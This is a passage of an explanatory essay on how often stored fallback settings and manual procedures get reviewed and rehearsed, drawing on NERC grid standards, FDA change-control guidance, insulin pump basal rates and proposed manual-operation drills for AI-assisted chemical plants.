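NERC's standards for the high-voltage grid show how often an industry with long experience of stored settings checks them, though they don't cover a battery on a distribution feeder. The relevant standards are PRC-012-2, which covers remedial action schemes; PRC-027-1 (*Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*), which covers relay settings; and CIP-010-5 (*Cyber Security*), the approved next version of the rules on changes to computer systems.

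| Subject | What owners or planners must do | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial action schemes | Evaluate the scheme against the present grid | 5 full calendar years |
| Remedial action schemes | Test that it works | 6 full calendar years, or 12 if its impact is limited |
| Relay coordination | Study the settings, or compare fault currents with a baseline | 6 calendar years |
| Computer systems | Look for unauthorized changes (high-impact systems) | 35 days |
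| Computer systems | Assess vulnerabilities | 15 months, with an active test every 36 months for high-impact systems |

NERC took the five-year interval for evaluating remedial action schemes from similar requirements in other standards and cites no measured rate of change. Planners may evaluate a scheme sooner if the grid changes materially, but the standard doesn't require it. However, the owner must get approval before putting a functional change to the scheme itself into service.

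Owners must also analyze every operation of a scheme, and every failure to operate, within 120 days. If they find a deficiency, they have another six months to submit a plan for correcting it. They may therefore submit the plan as late as about ten months after the event, although grid operators can restrict operation in the meantime.

Relays are set so that the one nearest a fault trips first. For example, two relays in series might follow the delay curve given earlier, with a threshold of 600 amperes and a time setting of 0.1 for the nearer one, and 800 amperes and 0.16 for the farther one. For a fault of 3,000 amperes, the farther relay waits 0.41 seconds longer. If new generators raise the fault current by 15 percent, the gap shrinks to 0.36 seconds, and if the current doubles, the gap shrinks to 0.25 seconds. An engineer who wants a gap of at least 0.3 seconds would have to change the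 settings at some point between a 15 percent increase and a doubling.

PRC-027-1 lets owners either repeat the full study every six years or compare fault currents with a recorded baseline and repeat the study only if the currents have changed by 15 percent or more. The second option resembles a review after each change, but owners need to make the comparison only once every six years. According to ReliabilityFirst (2021), one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, the first interval is even longer, from April 1, 2021, to December 31, 2027.

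One advantage of the baseline is that it stays fixed until the next study. If fault current rises by 10 percent before one comparison and another 10 percent before the next, the total rise is 21 percent and the owner has to do a study. If each comparison reset the baseline, as each promotion did for the drifting droop setting, neither rise would require a study.

But comparing against a baseline shows only what has changed since it was recorded. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved PRC-027-1 in 2018, it dropped its proposal to require an initial study showing that the relays were properly coordinated. Settings that were already wrong in 2021 can therefore pass the comparison in 2027.

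The rules for computer systems are moving away from baselines. The version now in force requires owners to keep a baseline of each system's approved software and open network ports, and to update it within 30 days of a change. CIP-010-5 drops the baseline and instead requires owners to authorize changes that alter the behavior of security controls, then check that those controls still work. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved CIP-010-5 in March, to accommodate software that no longer runs on one particular server. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) notes that operators may create, clone, move or remove virtual machines at any time, which makes a list tied to physical devices hard to maintain.

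Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 1, 2028, as the new version's effective date. But the rule sets the start at the first calendar quarter 24 months after May 26, 2026, which seems to mean July 1, 2028. Owners can adopt the new version early.

The old baseline record was the closest thing in these standards to a stored last authorized state. Under the new version, a utility that wants to be able to restore such a state will have to keep the record voluntarily. The new version also does not seem to require authorization for changes that leave security controls unaltered, such as a new droop setting.

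The gap between 35 days and five years is partly due to how hard each check is. A program needs only seconds to compare a device with a list of authorized changes, while engineers need a planning study to find out whether a scheme still suits the grid.

### Changes, expiry dates and simulated triggers

The most direct remedy is to review an approval whenever something it depends on changes. The record's list of dependencies identifies the affected approvals, if somebody reports the change. Suppose relevant changes occur once a year, people report nine out of ten of them, and an engineer takes two weeks to deal with each reported change. If the utility also does a full review every five years, the configuration is stale about 24 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent under the five-yearly reviews alone. Making the full reviews yearly reduces the share to 8 percent. Most of the remaining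 stale time comes from unreported changes, so scheduled full reviews are still worth doing.

An expiry date makes the controller stop using a configuration that nobody has reviewed in time and go to the next target. Without one, the old configuration stays available, and the stale share rises from 37 to 48 percent if yearly reviews slip to every 18 months.

If a utility approves the same curve for 500 batteries on one morning and forgets to renew it, all 500 lose the curve when the approval expires a year later. Staggered expiry dates and a warning a month ahead would make this much less likely.

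The controller can also apply the recoverability test to the approved configuration. Every few minutes, it can simulate the fallback to check whether the droop curve would keep charge and voltage within limits until an operator responded. If the simulation uses the measured capacity of the aged cells, it would reveal the problem with them, because runs that start near 35 percent charge would start ending below 20 percent. An engineer could then review the entry conditions before the fallback is triggered for real.

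However, the simulation can become outdated in the same way as the approval. In the 20 minutes before the control room updated its switch map, a simulation using that map would have shown no problem. NERC similarly notes that the results of relay studies are only as accurate as the network data behind them, and it requires owners to review those data when they develop new settings.

Once a review finds a problem, somebody still has to approve the correction. For medical devices, this can require a new marketing application, which gives the manufacturer a reason to postpone small corrections. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers of devices that use AI can avoid this by submitting a plan for future changes. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes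 the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), though other changes may still need one.

This resembles approving a range of droop settings in advance. It speeds up corrections, but it doesn't help detect when one is needed. It could also make a fallback become outdated sooner, because each update to the main algorithm can change the condition in which the fallback has to take over. A good plan would therefore test the fallback with every update.

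### Insulin rates that nobody revises

Programmed basal rates matter whenever an insulin pump's automation is unavailable, for example while a new sensor warms up, as *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* notes. But *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rates usually stay the same for several months between clinic visits. In the interview study *Patients’ and caregivers’ experiences of using continuous glucose monitoring*, only a minority of participants felt able to adjust their pump settings without a health professional.

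Gasca Garcia and colleagues also checked whether programmed basal rates were right, using about 45 days of data from each of 12 adults. They excluded the periods around meals and measured the change in glucose for each hour of the day. Glucose should stay level when the basal rate is right, but 286 of the 288 hourly values suggested a wrong setting. That count probably overstates the problem, because almost any measurement will differ slightly from the target of zero change. The largest deviations are more worrying. At the largest rise, 46 milligrams per deciliter an hour, glucose would go from 120 to 258 in three hours.

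These adults used older pumps without full automation, so the study suggests that programmed rates can be wrong even when people depend on them every day. It can't show whether the rates get worse once an algorithm takes over.

Trials that compare the two modes indicate roughly how large the mismatch can be. In *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 18 participants aged 14 to 70 averaged 24.2 units of basal insulin a day with their usual therapy and 18.2 with automation. Going back to the old rates would raise basal insulin by a third, or two units over an eight-hour night. For the patient in the earlier examples, whose glucose falls by 40 for each unit, the extra insulin would eventually cause a further drop of 80.

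The old rates may not have been too high, though. An algorithm can hold insulin back when glucose is falling, and these participants also took more boluses a day while it was running. Basal insulin hardly changed among the younger children in the same trial. In *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, automation delivered 17 percent more insulin overnight than the comparison therapy. So a pump can't make old rates safe just by reducing them all.

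The algorithm's records could help clinicians revise a pump's programmed basal rates. *Safety and Performance of the Omnipod Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that settings changed for 12 of 36 participants after only 48 hours of automation, to match the basal needs the controller had found. At each clinic visit, a pump could show how its programmed rates compare with those needs and let the clinician approve new rates.

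When the algorithm doesn't use the programmed rates in ordinary operation, as in the 780G, an error in them can stay hidden until the pump reverts to manual mode.

The t:slim's algorithm does use the programmed rates, which should make errors easier to notice, but settings that work best with an algorithm may be unsafe without it. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* describes two patients on this algorithm and reports that higher programmed rates often helped it lower glucose overnight and could allow stronger corrections. If the sensor fails, the pump delivers those raised rates with no algorithm to reduce them.

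None of these studies measured what happens to people who revert to a rate nobody has revised, so the size of the harm is unknown.

### Rehearsing the fallback

Up-to-date settings don't help if a switch has seized or nobody remembers the procedure. The formula for staleness also gives the share of time that the fallback is unusable because of a hidden breakdown, if $\lambda$ is the rate of breakdowns. With one breakdown every 20 years, the share is 2.5 percent with yearly tests, 14 percent with tests every six years and 25 percent with tests every 12. NERC acknowledges that some regions had been testing remedial action schemes more often than its standard requires. It describes the longer intervals as a balance between the resources needed for testing and the risk from undiscovered failures.

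Testing a whole scheme at once often isn't feasible because the last step may disconnect customers. Owners may therefore test it in segments, each with its own deadline, and a correct operation during a real event counts as a test of the segments that took part. As a result, a scheme can meet the standard even if nobody has ever seen it work from beginning to end.

These tests also reveal little about the people involved. In the 2018 rule that approved PRC-027-1, FERC also approved a standard on training staff in topics essential to real-time operation. That training is necessary, but it doesn't show that a crew can take over under difficult conditions.

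One proposal would make chemical plants prove this by running for 72 hours without their AI layer. In most plants, AI adjusts the targets of existing controllers, while separate safety systems can still shut the unit down. The better the AI works, the less practice operators get, and the newest operators may never have run the unit without it. The plant would time how long a crew takes to reach stable manual control, perhaps with a target of 30 minutes, and record errors and the share of staff who have taken part. For a while afterward, the AI would only give advice, so that people could compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

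The argument relies mostly on evidence of skill loss in other fields, such as aviation. Nobody seems to have measured such loss across chemical plants that use AI. The proposal's main example is a hypothetical distillation column whose crew needs much longer than expected to regain control.

An obvious objection to the drills is their cost. If each of four crews does one 72-hour drill a year, the plant runs without AI for 12 days, or about 3 percent of the year. The extra staff and planning may then matter more than the lost efficiency. Whether the drills are worth it also depends on whether the plant could shut down instead. Unlike a hospital or a waterworks, a plant that can shut down safely and whose customers can wait may not need people to run it for three days at all.

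The other objection is that a rehearsal can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Suppose each rehearsal has a chance $q$ of causing a serious upset, the plant really needs the fallback $d$ times a year, and the fallback silently stops working $\mu$ times a year. If an upset is as bad as a failure of the fallback when needed, the expected number of bad events a year with a rehearsal every $T$ years is roughly

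$$\frac{q}{T}+\frac{d\mu T}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2q}{d\mu}}.$$

Suppose, using invented rates, that the plant needs the fallback once every five years and the fallback stops working once every 20. If one rehearsal in 100 causes an upset, the best interval between rehearsals is about 17 months. The interval rises to about four and a half years if one in ten causes an upset, and falls to just over five months if only one in 1,000 does. Safer rehearsals are therefore worth holding more often. If skills fade faster than equipment breaks, crews need to practice more often than the plant needs a full test, and they can do so on a simulator without any risk to the plant.

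However, a simulator can't show whether the real valves respond, and a drill that everyone expects on a quiet afternoon will probably make the crew look better than it is. A plant that has never run without its AI layer has no good estimate of $q$, and its first rehearsal may well be its riskiest. The plant could start by running one control loop without the AI for an hour on a day shift, with the safety systems armed and an agreed point at which the AI comes back on.
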